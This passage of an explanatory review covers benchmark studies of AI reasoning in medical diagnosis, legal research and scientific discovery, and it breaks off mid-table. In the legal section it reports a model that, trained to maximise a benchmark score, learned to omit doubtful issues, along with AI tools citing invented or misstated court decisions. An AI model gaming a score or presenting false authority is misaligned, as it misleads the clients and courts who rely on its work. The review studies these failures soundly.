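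If the original ratio still held, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about three to four hours. Ord's constant failure rate would give a 99% horizon of only 14 minutes, but that extrapolates far beyond the data. Ord has since abandoned the constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, and now thinks that agents' failure rates probably decline during a task. If so, a constant rate overestimates success on tasks shorter than the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon would be even shorter than 14 minutes.

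*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curves cannot establish such a decline, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape even if the failure rate is constant within every task. The hospital example with 57% success shows this. Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within each task, the chance that two runs of a 30-minute task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a similar 60-minute task succeeds. If failures become more likely later in a task, the long run should succeed less often than the two short runs both do.

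Zhao's estimates suggested that failure rates rise during a task for all five of the strongest models in METR's older data. In the newer data, this held for three of the five models that allowed the same comparison. It held for none of ten models when the analysis included only tasks with measured human times. The method also assumes that short and long tasks have the same mix of difficulty, so an apparent rise may only mean that longer tasks are harder for an agent than their human times suggest. It is therefore still unclear whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on.

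Requiring success on every run shortens the horizon too. Zhao cites a calculation by Merlet Echavarría that the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for a single run. All of these horizons come from software tasks that a program can score. An agent with a 16-hour horizon on those tasks may not be able to handle 16 hours of a doctor's or lawyer's work, where somebody has to ask for some of the relevant facts.

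## Where diagnostic reasoning breaks

A doctor rarely has all the facts at the start of a case. The patient volunteers some of them, and others come only from questions and tests that the doctor has to think of. Take a fictional 34-year-old man who has been coughing for six weeks and sweats at night. His diagnosis runs through six steps:

1. Gather findings. He has lost weight, and a chest X-ray shows enlarged lymph nodes near both lungs.
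2. List the candidate diseases, which doctors call the differential diagnosis. Tuberculosis, sarcoidosis (an inflammatory disease) and lymphoma (a cancer of the lymphatic system) would all fit.
3. Choose tests that tell the candidates apart. The doctor orders a sputum test for tuberculosis and a biopsy of a lymph node.
4. Revise the list. The sputum test is negative, which makes tuberculosis less likely but does not exclude it.
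5. Conclude. The biopsy shows the cells typical of Hodgkin lymphoma.
6. Treat. He starts chemotherapy.

In practice, doctors cycle through steps 1 to 4 several times. *Clinical Agents* (Ge, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes diagnosis as starting with a set of hypotheses, then collecting evidence to narrow and revise the set until clinicians can reach a conclusion.

Now suppose the doctor hears that the man's brother had tuberculosis last year, and settles on that diagnosis at step 2. The biopsy then seems unnecessary, the negative sputum test looks like a false negative, and the man takes antibiotics for months while the cancer spreads. Every later step is reasonable if he has tuberculosis. Doctors call this early commitment premature closure. A common cause is anchoring, or giving too much weight to the first information. Human doctors do it too, and *Medical reasoning in LLMs* (Moëll,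 Sand Aronsson and Akbar, 2025) lists anchoring among the usual biases behind their diagnostic errors.

### Cases revealed in stages

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The newest models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each case has questions about the differential diagnosis, tests, final diagnosis and treatment, plus some miscellaneous questions. Each model went through every case three times, seeing one stage at a time with its earlier answers still in view.

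Average accuracy over all questions was between 81% and 90%. The researchers' hospital group, in Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, reports that every model found the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. On the differential, however, the failure rate often exceeded 80%. (The press release claims this for all of the models, which is stronger than the paper's wording.)

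The scoring rule explains much of this contrast. The questions ask for every option that applies. Medical students matched each free-text response to the options and counted it as a failure unless it included all the right options and no wrong ones. A model that judged each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, would get all ten right only 20% of the time, for a failure rate of 80%.

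Compared with questions about tests, accuracy was 13 percentage points higher for the final diagnosis and 8 points lower for the differential. This 21-point gap is much smaller than the gap under strict scoring, so the paper's accuracy figures appear to give partial credit. If so, strict scoring does not explain the 21 points. Some of the gap must come from the order of the questions, because the differential comes before the test results, when a case is harder for anyone. The study had no physician group to measure how much harder.

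Rao and colleagues also introduce a combined score, PrIME-LLM, to reward models that do equally well at every stage. They plot a model's five accuracies on a radar chart and divide the enclosed area by the area for a perfect model. This equals the average product of neighbouring accuracies, so a model with 90% accuracy at every stage scores 0.81. Scores ranged from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4. They are more spread out than plain accuracy largely because of this multiplication, and the two measures rank the models almost identically (correlation 0.98).

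Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* quotes the researchers' conclusion that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers". The models' failure rates can't establish this, because an answer counts as a failure whether it lists one disease too many or only one disease. The models also received the next findings regardless of their answers, so a poor differential could not affect the final diagnosis. In a clinic it could, because doctors would not order a biopsy for a disease missing from the list.

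The researchers left optional reasoning settings and web search off, which may have lowered the models' scores. They also could not rule out that the models had seen these published cases in training, which would have raised the scores.

### Deciding when the evidence is enough

*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), released in September, measures early commitment more directly. The researchers divided 1,050 published case reports into single observations, about 26 per case, and showed them to the model one by one. After each observation, the model could wait or end the case by choosing one of ten diagnoses. In every case, they marked a sufficiency boundary, the first point at which the evidence rules out all nine wrong diagnoses. For the man with the cough, the boundary is the biopsy result.

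All nine models in the main experiments often answered too early or too late. Turning on thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it acts, increased early answers in all seven models tested with it. The table shows four of these seven. Accuracy covers only the cases the model answered.

| Model | Early answers, thinking off → on (%) | Accuracy, thinking off → on (%) |
|---|---|---|
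| Qwen3-8B | 99.1 → 99.7 | 10.9 → 11.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3 → 99.6 | 59.2 → 13.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6 → 94.1 | 72.9 → 36.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6 → 97.3 | 70.5 → 28.5 |

One possible reason is that developers train thinking models largely on questions that contain enough information to answer. Nobody has tested this explanation here.

When the researchers blocked all answers before the boundary, accuracy in the cases that had ended early rose by 29.6 to 48.4 points, depending on the model. No hospital could use this block, because it requires knowing in advance which observation will settle the case. In practice, an early answer is not always a mistake. Doctors often treat a probable disease before they have excluded every other one, as they would for the breathless woman with a suspected clot if the scanner were busy.

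The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.8, failed in the opposite way. It answered early in only 11.3% of cases, but in 59.8% it never answered, even after the last observation. Its accuracy was 34.2% with missing answers counted as errors. When it answered, it was right about 85% of the time.

The order of the evidence also mattered. Feng and colleagues shuffled the observations before the boundary and left the rest alone, so the model had the same facts when it reached the boundary. The shuffling changed the outcome in 29.0% to 52.9% of cases. Where a model reached the boundary in both versions, it gave the ten diagnoses nearly the same probabilities but often acted differently.

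The researchers added to each of 318 cases a misleading observation that pointed to one of the wrong diagnoses, like the brother's tuberculosis. Each observation had a weak and a strong version, matched in type and format and placed at the same point. The strong version lowered final accuracy by up to 26.7 points compared with the weak one. Strong evidence for tuberculosis should make a model consider it more likely, but the models were still wrongly swayed after the remaining evidence had arrived. Even when the misleading observation came after the boundary, models ranked the correct diagnosis first less often at the end.

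These cases are more clear-cut than most because the researchers kept only those in which three language models agreed on where to place the boundary, which favours diseases with one decisive finding. People checked only some of the placements, but moving the boundary by one or two observations did not change the overall pattern.

### Recovering from a wrong first guess

Committing early to a diagnosis would do less harm if models went back for missing evidence. ClinicalAgents, a system built by Ge and colleagues, is designed to make them do this. An orchestrator model calls other agents for tasks such as reading scans or planning treatment. After each hypothesis, the orchestrator lists the critical evidence that is still missing. If any is missing, the system returns to the stage that could supply it, such as the patient's history for a symptom or the imaging stage for a scan. The system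 also searches guidelines and past cases for findings that usually matter in similar patients.

When the first hypothesis was wrong, the system went back in 83% of cases and reached the correct diagnosis in 64%, so more than a third still ended in a wrong diagnosis. Ge and colleagues do not report how often the underlying model, GPT-5.2, recovers without the system, or how often going back replaces a right hypothesis with a wrong one. The system goes back when evidence is missing rather than when there are signs that the hypothesis is wrong, so it can also do so when the first hypothesis was good.

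Results on MedChain, a benchmark of real cases in five linked stages, suggest that the gain in diagnosis is small. On a scale from 1 to 5, a judge model gave GPT-5.2's diagnoses an average of 2.88 and the full system's 2.99. The improvement in choosing tests was larger, from 0.387 for GPT-5.2 alone to 0.482 within the system. This score is the number of tests on both the model's list and the reference list, divided by the number on either. Two lists of five tests that share three would score 3/7, or 0.43. Checking for missing evidence seems to help most with the step it addresses directly, though the lists still overlap by less than half.

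### Missing knowledge or bad inference

A model may misdiagnose the man with the cough because it lacks the information that lymphoma can cause night sweats, or because it has that information and still gives the brother's illness too much weight. Access to a textbook would help in the first case but not necessarily in the second.

Two error analyses of small models attribute errors mainly to gaps in medical knowledge. For *MEDCOAST*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) read 50 reasoning chains from models with at most 9 billion parameters. Of the 30 chains that ended in a wrong answer, 63.3% had a gap in medical knowledge and 43.3% repeated earlier steps. Only 6.7% contained the evidence for the right answer but failed to choose it. However, the category definitions make this result more likely. The inference category covers only that last kind of failure, while the knowledge category includes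 any clinically incorrect reasoning that whoever read the chain attributed to missing knowledge.

The second analysis has a similar problem. In *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Ferrazzi, Soroa and Agerri (2025) asked eleven doctors to review 75 answers from an 8-billion-parameter model, with one doctor per answer. They conclude that limited knowledge is the model's main limitation. But the faults they describe include overemphasising isolated details and failing to take in the patient's full history, which are closer to bad inference than to missing knowledge.

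The paper's training experiment better separates the effects of reasoning practice and medical knowledge. A Llama model trained only on questions and answers averaged 51.6%. Adding reasoning chains to the training data raised this to 54.3%, and using chains written with the help of medical articles from Wikipedia raised it to 56.7%. Reasoning practice and extra knowledge therefore contributed about equally.

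Moëll and colleagues examined the reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, on 100 MedQA questions. It got 93 right, and a clinician among the researchers analysed the seven errors. Some were plainly factual. In one, the model correctly identified an enzyme, hexokinase, but gave its maximum reaction speed as high when it is low. In another, it overestimated how far a baby's age limits the use of indomethacin, a drug that closes a blood vessel near the heart, and so chose surgery too early.

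Other errors are failures of inference. When a newborn was vomiting bile, the model fixed on the classic picture of a blocked bowel and failed to account for conflicting findings. When a patient's leg had lost its blood supply, the model identified the cause and the right operation but skipped the next step, which the question asked for: a drip of the blood thinner heparin. By this reading, knowledge and inference each account for several of the seven errors, but seven is too few to show which kind is more common.

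Wrong answers came with longer reasoning chains. Moëll and colleagues found that responses under 5,000 characters were usually right, and they suggest using length as a rough guide to confidence. Hard questions probably produce both long chains and wrong answers, so this finding does not show that writing more caused the errors. Length could still help a reviewer decide which chains to read first, but the threshold is based on only seven errors and needs testing on other questions and models.

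Tests give better evidence of bad inference when the models clearly have the necessary knowledge. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* (2026) used an exam in prenatal diagnosis. ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored perfectly on matching questions, which mostly test recall. On case descriptions that required combining the history, the stage of pregnancy and test results, even the best model scored up to 25 points below the chief physician.

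Feng and colleagues also argue that missing knowledge is not the whole explanation. Models that had not yet answered by the boundary assigned the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.70 to 0.86. That average excludes cases the models had answered early, and recognising a disease in a list of ten takes less knowledge than naming it unaided. Even so, these models often identified the correct diagnosis but delayed answering.

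A further experiment in the same study gets closest to separating the causes. The researchers built software that gives a model reference notes from other case reports and has a separate call to the model check the evidence before it submits a diagnosis. They then varied only the notes, on 200 cases with five models:

| Notes supplied | Qwen3.8-27B accuracy (%) | Claude Opus 4.8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
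| None | 63.0 | 77.5 |
| Random pages | 64.0 | 78.5 |
| Pages relevant to the case | 67.0 | 80.5 |
| The same pages, arranged to compare the candidates | 72.0 | 84.5 |
| Full system, which follows links to further pages | 75.5 | 86.5 |

Giving the models relevant pages added 3 to 5 points across all five, so missing knowledge was part of the problem. Showing which findings the candidate diagnoses share and which distinguish them added another 4 to 6 points, although the pages were the same. The models therefore did not use some of the facts they were given well until those facts were arranged for comparison.

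Missing knowledge and faulty reasoning both explain some diagnostic errors, in proportions that depend on the model. Small models lack many facts, which is consistent with the distillation experiment in which a student model learned to write like an expert without gaining the expert's knowledge. Stronger models have more knowledge, and their remaining errors have more to do with weighing evidence and deciding when to stop.

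### Comparisons with physicians

Some of the strongest results for AI come from the stage where Rao and colleagues found models weakest. In a study in *Science* in April 2026, summarised by epocrates, Brodeur and colleagues gave a language model 76 emergency department cases and had physicians rate its differential diagnoses without knowing who had written them. The model's lead was largest at triage, when staff first assess a patient and have the least information. At that stage, it identified the correct diagnosis or one close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for attending physicians.

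The two studies are compatible because they use different scoring rules. For the man with the cough, a list that includes lymphoma but omits sarcoidosis contains the right diagnosis but fails under the stricter rule. Physicians might also fail most of the time if they had to reproduce the MSD Manual's list exactly. In an emergency department, including the right disease probably matters more than matching a reference list, although an omitted disease can be the dangerous one.

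Research on real patients in China had similar results. *Performance evaluation of large language models* compared five models with 15 junior emergency physicians on the records of 154 patients from early 2025. DeepSeek-V3 got the main diagnosis right in 90.0% of cases, GPT-4o and Grok 3 in 86.0%, and the physicians in 77.5%. All five models produced more comprehensive differential diagnoses than the physicians. More experienced doctors might have done better. In *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians*, expert physicians reached 92% and GPT-4o 99%, but the researchers saw no clear evidence that the models were better at diagnosis.

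In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a study from Kenya, models beat clinicians on most measures of quality, including the accuracy of clinical reasoning. The clinicians often left out critical information. The models wrote much longer answers, which gave them more room to mention every possible diagnosis and precaution. Part of their lead may therefore reflect how much a busy clinician is willing to write.

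Besides diagnosing patients, doctors must decide how to care for them. In *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations*, a study of 1,000 emergency visits, GPT-4-turbo was 43% to 58% accurate in deciding whether to admit a patient, depending on the prompt, while resident physicians were 83% accurate. The model was also less accurate than the residents in decisions about scans (74% against 79%), but more accurate in decisions about antibiotics (83% against 78%). It is several generations old, so the size of these gaps is weak evidence about current systems. The study does show that performance can differ widely between decisions about the same patient.

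In all of these comparisons, the models worked from written cases. When the patients were real, someone had already talked to them, examined them and chosen what to record. The results are good evidence that models can interpret a competent doctor's notes as well as many doctors can, but much weaker evidence that they could have produced those notes. Brodeur and colleagues call for prospective trials, which would test the models' effect on patients as they arrive.

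### Agents that have to ask

Agent benchmarks add the missing first step, but use simulated patients. In *MedConsultBench*, Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on whole consultations, including treatment and the patient's questions afterwards. Like Fang and colleagues, they found that agents often reach the right diagnosis by a poor process.

Their benchmark breaks each case into minimal facts, such as "fever for 3 days" or "no chest pain". For every diagnosis, the researchers used past cases, guidelines and clinicians' judgement to select up to 12 facts that a doctor should normally have before reaching it. One measure is the share of these facts the agent obtained before making a diagnosis. An agent that names the right disease after collecting 3 of 12 facts gets credit for the diagnosis but scores low on history-taking. Other measures count redundant questions and compare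 the order of the agent's questions with the order in 35,792 real online consultations.

In many consultations where the model reached a correct diagnosis, its questioning was incomplete or inefficient, and in many its medication plan had several flaws. A program found these flaws by checking each plan against rules on doses, drug interactions and conditions that make a drug unsafe. The models generally did worst in the follow-up stage, where they have to change the plan in response to new information, such as a patient mentioning after the prescription that she is pregnant.

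The simulated patient limits what we can conclude from these scores. It answers only questions that fit one of 100 types taken from the real consultations and deflects the rest, so an agent can lose marks for a sensible question that online doctors rarely ask. Real patients may answer such a question, but they also forget symptoms, misunderstand what the doctor wants to know and start with details such as a brother's tuberculosis.

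## Where legal reasoning breaks

Like a doctor, a lawyer has to draw out the relevant facts. A lawyer also has to find the rule that makes them relevant and show where it comes from. In the lender's case, a full chain of reasoning has six steps:

1. Find the issues. Is the claim out of time, and did the £50 restart the six-year period?
2. Find the authority. A statute sets the period, and court decisions explain what counts as a part payment.
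3. State the rule. A payment restarts the period if the borrower made it towards this debt before the six years ran out.
4. Apply it to the facts. The borrower paid in time, and the bank transfer carried the loan's reference number.
5. Meet the counter-argument. The borrower says the £50 settled a separate fee. The lender answers that the reference number points to the loan.
6. Conclude. The claim is probably in time.

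*LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) grades chains of legal reasoning on whether their steps are well ordered, complete, correct and free of repetition. When a task prescribes the steps, a program checks only their type and order, so a well-arranged chain that rests on a repealed statute could still score highly.

### Missed issues

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models notice the issues a court had to decide. Its dataset, LEGIT, is built from 24,406 Korean court judgments, 300 of which form the test set. A model receives the facts and the claim, then predicts the court's order and gives its reasons.

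To grade the reasons, Lee and colleagues had a language model turn each judgment into a tree. The claim and the court's order are at the top, and the issues the order depended on are below them, each with the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion. In one case, the beneficiaries of an accident policy sued the insurer after a death. The insurer had to pay only if the death was an accident under the contract, and an accident had to be sudden, fortuitous and external.

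A model earns 5 of the 10 points for the right order. If there are *N* issues below the top, it earns 2/*N* points for each one it raises and another 3/*N* if it also reaches the court's conclusion on that issue. With four issues, a model that raises three and gets two of them right earns 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 points, plus 5 if its order is right.

GPT-4.1, the best of 12 models, averaged 5.71. A model that always predicted the right order but gave no reasons would score 5. All 12 models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

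The deeper an issue lay in the tree, the more often models missed it. Among the issues they raised, they made more mistakes on those near the top, where a conclusion depends on several others. In the insurance case, the small Korean model EXAONE-3.5 never listed the three conditions for an accident. OpenAI's o3 got the facts wrong, concluding from a paramedic's report that the person had choked.

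Models were also more likely to get an issue wrong if they had missed or misjudged the issues below it. Lee and colleagues conclude that errors spread up the tree, but a difficult case could also cause the higher and lower mistakes independently. The clearest evidence about causes is that giving models the statutes and decisions the court had cited raised scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points, so missing legal knowledge explains part of the problem but not most of it.

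Training a small model to maximise its LEGIT score led it to get more orders and issues right but raise fewer issues overall, probably because it learned to leave out the doubtful ones. That is a fault in a legal adviser, since the opponent will look for those issues.

Two groups of licensed lawyers also graded responses to 44 of the problems. Their scores agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement with the lawyers was 0.62 to 0.74 for the stronger judge models and 0.20 for the weakest open model. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the judge that Lee and colleagues examined most closely, graded too leniently and often accepted a similar but different legal concept as a match. It also produced the published scores, so these are probably too high.

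### Working out what happened

The facts in LEGIT come from court judgments, so a court has already decided what happened. Officials who enforce environmental law have to work that out themselves. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns real Chinese enforcement cases into 2,521 test items covering 14 tasks, from screening complaints to setting penalties. Most of the researchers are at Tsinghua University, and one works for an agency of China's environment ministry. The table gives the range of scores for the five leading models on some of these tasks.

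| Task | Scores of the five leading models |
|---|---|
| Choose the type of penalty | 82.8–89.4 |
| Reason step by step to the penalty | 80.1–85.3 |
| Extract evidence from documents | 66.5–97.3 |
| Combine evidence into one account | 23.6–49.5 |
| Detect contradictory evidence | 22.5–29.1 |

The models did well when they only had to match settled facts to a rule. GPT-5.5 scored 97.3 at extracting evidence but 23.6 at combining it, the lowest of the five.

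In one contradiction task, a livestock farm is accused of discharging too much phosphate. An official laboratory measured 0.87 milligrams per litre at the outlet, above the limit of 0.5. The farm's monitor showed an average of 0.31 on the same day, but its probe was about two metres from the official sampling point and had no calibration record. The model has to decide which of eight documents support the violation and which conflict with them. It passes only if it identifies both groups exactly and explains each conflict. This strict rule accounts for some of the low scores, as it did for differential diagnoses. GPT-5.5 wrote the contradictory documents and people then reviewed them, so the contradictions may differ from those in real files.

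In another task, the model reviews a penalty by identifying the industry, then the violation, and then judging whether the penalty was too light, too heavy or appropriate. Yang and colleagues count a correct verdict as a failure if the earlier steps are missing or inconsistent with it. Someone guessing would get the verdict right a third of the time, but all three answers right only about 2% of the time, given four options for each of the first two questions. The leading models scored 70.4 to 75.6, so most of their correct verdicts did not come from guessing. However, the earlier steps are also multiple-choice, so a model can still pick the right violation for a bad reason.

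Letting models think before they answered had mixed effects. It raised DeepSeek V4-Pro's score for screening complaints by 31.7 points but lowered its score for extracting evidence by 13.2 points. The extraction score of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, fell from 64.8 to 16.5. In one example, Qwen began analysing the violation when it should have been copying out evidence, and added details that were not in the documents.

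### Comparing a case with an earlier one

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, courts generally have to follow precedents, which are the decisions of higher courts in similar cases. A lawyer whose client would lose under a precedent tries to distinguish it, which means showing a difference between the two cases that justifies a different result.

Suppose a borrower in an earlier case sent a part payment with a letter naming the loan, and the lender won. In the present case, the borrower sent no letter and also owed a £50 fee, the same amount as the payment. Both differences help the borrower. The lender can downplay the missing letter if another fact serves the same purpose, such as the reference number on the transfer. But if the borrower's banking app filled in that number automatically, it is weak evidence, and the matching fee may outweigh it. The missing letter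 would then be a good reason to decide the present case differently.

*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2026) divides this kind of comparison into three tasks. The researchers work at the University of Pittsburgh and the Technical University of Munich.

- Task 1: list the distinctions. These are facts that helped the earlier winner but are missing now, and new facts that favour the side that lost before.
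- Task 2: take one distinction and decide whether a lawyer could emphasise it, and whether the opponent could downplay it. The model gets a diagram of which facts support which legal points, and how strongly.
- Task 3: list every significant distinction, meaning those that a lawyer can emphasise and the opponent cannot downplay.

The cases come from trade secret law, which protects confidential business information. Each case is a list of four facts chosen by a program, and another program computes the correct answers from fixed rules. Each task used 253 pairs of cases.

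All six models solved every pair in Task 1. In Task 2, the five reasoning models scored between 64.82% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 92.09% (GPT-5). In Task 3, they scored between 11.46% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 33.99% (Qwen3-235B with thinking). Without thinking, Qwen3 scored 30.04% in Task 2, close to the 25% expected from guessing two yes-or-no answers, and 0% in Task 3.

Task 3 is harder partly because one mistake makes the whole list wrong. Zhang and colleagues discuss an example with four distinctions. If each model assessed four distinctions independently with its Task 2 accuracy, Gemini 2.5 Flash would get the full list right 18% of the time and Qwen3 38%, not far above their actual results. GPT-5 would get it right 72% of the time, but it scored less than 34%. Combining distinctions therefore seems to be a separate difficulty for GPT-5, which was the best model at assessing single ones. This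 calculation is rough because the number of distinctions varies and the pairs differed between tasks.

For example, in one reasoning chain, GPT-OSS-120B judged a distinction significant because it found no other fact supporting the same legal point. Another fact did support that point, but by a different route through the diagram, which the model missed. Its conclusion was therefore wrong, even though what it wrote about the route it checked may have been right.

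Models also wrote more when they were wrong. In Task 2, GPT-5 averaged 4,456 tokens on wrong answers and 3,081 on right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models get stuck in unproductive loops. But harder questions probably lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes, as in Moëll and colleagues' medical study. Thinking also helped Qwen3 a great deal overall.

These are 2025 models. The cases are artificial, which has the advantage that a model cannot simply recall how a court decided. But in real cases, somebody first has to find the relevant facts in pages of narrative, some of it irrelevant, and lawyers can disagree about how strongly a fact supports a point.

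### Research from start to finish

Legal research agents have to find the law themselves. In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models released between February and June 2026 on 413 questions about US law. The researchers work for Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. Fifteen practising lawyers wrote and reviewed the questions, the reference answers and about nine grading criteria per question. The agents could search the web and a database of court decisions, open documents and search within them.

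A judge model counted an answer as fully correct only if it met every criterion and all its citations checked out. Partial credit is the share of criteria met, weighted by importance.

| Model | Fully correct (%) | Partial credit (%) | Average turns | Fully correct without tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9 | 85.4 | 11.7 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0 | 83.4 | 58.5 | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5 | 85.6 | 25.2 | 7.3 |
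| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5 | 75.3 | 99.6 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6 | 68.0 | 46.6 | 2.2 |

The difference between the top two models is small enough to be due to chance. The gap between partial credit and fully correct answers is much larger, mostly because a fully correct answer must meet every criterion. Even so, the failed answers often had serious omissions. About 41% of them missed a criterion in the most important category, which includes the central legal conclusion. Many of the others lacked a specific statute or decision they needed.

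In one question, a haulage company leased two refrigerated trailers that both broke down, and the manufacturer went bankrupt before repairing them. The company wants to know whether it can stop paying the lessor. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight genuine authorities but met only 11 of the 12 criteria. Kimi K2.6 made 174 tool calls and met all 12, but cited no authority. Grok 4.3 never opened the database of decisions and earned 76% of the credit. All three failed, but Claude's answer would need much less work than the other two before a lawyer could use it.

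Across all models, 20.4% of answers were fully correct when the question involved several or conflicting authorities, compared with 29.9% for other questions. The first group had slightly fewer grading criteria per question on average, so the number of criteria does not explain the gap. Questions about whether a rule was still in force were no harder than average. The share of fully correct answers also varied by area of law, from 14.9% in family law to 44.2% in health law.

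Models that searched more did not necessarily score higher. Claude Opus 4.8 took the fewest turns of all 13 models, while Kimi K2.6 took nearly 100 and scored much lower. This compares different models, so it does not show that a given model would do as well with less searching. Each model answered every question only once, so the results do not measure how consistent its answers are.

Harvey, a company that builds AI agents for lawyers, released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026. The agent must produce finished legal work from the documents of a particular client matter, so LAB tests whether it can use a given file properly, while *Legal Research Bench* tests whether it can find the law. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, also require an answer to meet every criterion.

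According to LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026), law firms could ask competing vendors to report their results on LAB. Harvey, which launched LAB, is one of those vendors, so outside tests are important. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) describes one with 120 private tasks from 24 practice areas, though Harvey wrote these tasks too. Vals AI runs another version with some changes and warns that the two sets of results are not comparable. A firm comparing vendors therefore needs to know which version each score comes from.

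### False authority

A legal argument that cites a false authority has a false premise but can still be valid, which makes the error hard to notice. Suppose the lender's lawyer cites a decision holding that any payment by a borrower restarts the six-year period. Under such a rule, the lender would win even if the £50 was for the fee.

An AI might cite a decision that does not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented. Anyone with access to a legal database can catch such an error by looking up the citation.

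The decision might also exist but say something else. Perhaps the court in that case ruled only on a payment sent with a letter naming the loan. Looking up the citation would then confirm only that the case is real, and the lawyer would have to read it to find the mistake. Busy readers can miss such mistakes, as physicians did in Chanda and colleagues' study. A decision can also be real and accurately quoted but no longer law because a higher court has overruled it.

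The most cited measurement is by Magesh and colleagues (2025), who found that commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, as Drozdov and colleagues report. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it, so these figures are not the share of answers that contained an invented case. The tests date from 2024, so they are weak evidence of current tools' error rates.

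*Legal Research Bench* reports a newer but narrower figure. In 4.3% of runs, the answer met every criterion but failed because a link was invalid or did not lead to the authority the model claimed. Another 27.2% of runs were fully correct, so about one in seven of the otherwise complete answers had a faulty link. Some of these may only have been broken links to real cases, and the figure excludes bad citations in answers that failed for other reasons, so it does not measure the overall rate of false authority.

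A program cannot find misused citations just by checking whether a court's judgment cites the same decisions. Lee and colleagues found at least 25 Korean Supreme Court decisions that stated the same point of law, but each judgment cited only one or two of them. A program using this check would mark most correct citations as wrong, so Lee and colleagues left citation accuracy out of LEGIT.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about filings that contained material invented by AI. It had more than 500 entries by November 2025, including filings by people without a lawyer, and was growing by a few a day. The database shows that the problem is common enough to occupy many courts, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many invented cases went unnoticed. Real cases cited for claims they don't support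 are probably underrepresented, since they are harder to spot.

### Comparisons with lawyers

None of these benchmarks measures how often a practising lawyer would pass under the same rules. A lawyer with a few hours and no reviewer might also miss one of nine criteria, so a 42.9% pass rate may be less poor than it sounds. Studies that compare AI with people, or people with and without AI, are more favourable to AI.

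In October 2025, Vals AI published a comparison of AI products and lawyers on US legal research questions. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The scoring gave partial credit, which suits AI better than requiring complete answers, but the lawyers received it too. The result is good evidence that AI can match lawyers on self-contained research questions. The comparison did not test drawing facts out of a client or deciding which question to research.

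In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in which upper-year law students completed six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with a legal research tool called Vincent AI, or without AI. Both systems improved the quality of the work. The statistically significant productivity gains ranged from 34% to 140% with o1-preview and from 38% to 115% with Vincent AI.

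Students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also introduced some hallucinations. Students using Vincent AI, which bases its answers on legal sources it retrieves, by contrast had about as many hallucinations as students without AI. This suggests that AI can improve legal work without adding false authority if it works from real sources. However, the participants were students, and experienced lawyers may gain less.

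Drozdov and colleagues also report that judge models matched or exceeded lawyers at grading answers. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of three lawyers on 87.4% of the criteria, while two individual lawyers agreed with each other on 83.4%. But agreeing with another individual is a harder standard than agreeing with a majority. The lawyers' figure implies that each lawyer agreed with the majority about 92% of the time, partly because the lawyer's own vote counts towards it. The judge model is therefore good enough to rank agents, but the comparison does not show that it grades better than a lawyer.

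## Where scientific reasoning breaks

A lawyer can usually look up the authority that settles a question. A scientist who is trying to find something unknown has nothing to look up, and has to work towards the answer in a cycle:

1. Hypothesis: propose an explanation that could turn out to be wrong. The unknown liquid from earlier might be methyl propanoate.
2. Test: work out what the hypothesis predicts, and choose a measurement that could contradict it, such as the position of the CH₂ signal.
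3. Evidence: take the measurement. The signal is far from where methyl propanoate would put it.
4. Revision: change the hypothesis if the evidence contradicts it. Ethyl acetate fits the signal, so it becomes the new hypothesis and needs a test of its own.

Much scientific work does not need this cycle. A technician who measures the melting point of a known compound follows an established procedure, and the main risk is getting a step wrong. Agents are good at carrying out such procedures but much less reliable at discovering something new.

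### Known procedures and open questions

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of work in more than 25,000 runs across eight domains.

| Kind of work | Domain | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
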